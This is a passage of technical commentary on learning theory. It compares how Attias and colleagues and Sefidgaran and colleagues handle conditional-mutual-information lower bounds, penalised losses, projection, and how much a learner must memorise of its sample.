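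Attias and colleagues close this loophole for learners that may return any vector. Outside the allowed set, their loss is the smallest value of ℓ(v,z) + |w − v| over allowed vectors v, so a vector of length 32 is penalised for its distance from the set. Projecting an output back onto the allowed set then never raises the excess risk or the CMI, so the lower limit still applies. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute does not meet the theorem's conditions, and say that the tracing argument fails because of the substitute's length.

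Their other version preserves the expected risk to within order n^(−r) for any r below 1/2, but the projection depends on μ, which a learner doesn't know, so a learner can't carry out this construction. If μ were known, returning the best vector for it would give zero excess risk without using the sample. Attias and colleagues require one learner to be accurate on every distribution, and only then choose the distribution on which the adversary can trace it.

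A learner can therefore have a small gap without memorising, but the theorem that it must memorise to reach a small excess risk still holds. That theorem concerns the number of memorised examples rather than the fraction. For L = 1, a learner with a million examples can run the penalised algorithm on 400 chosen at random and reach an excess risk of 0.1. Its output then contains no information about the other 999,600.
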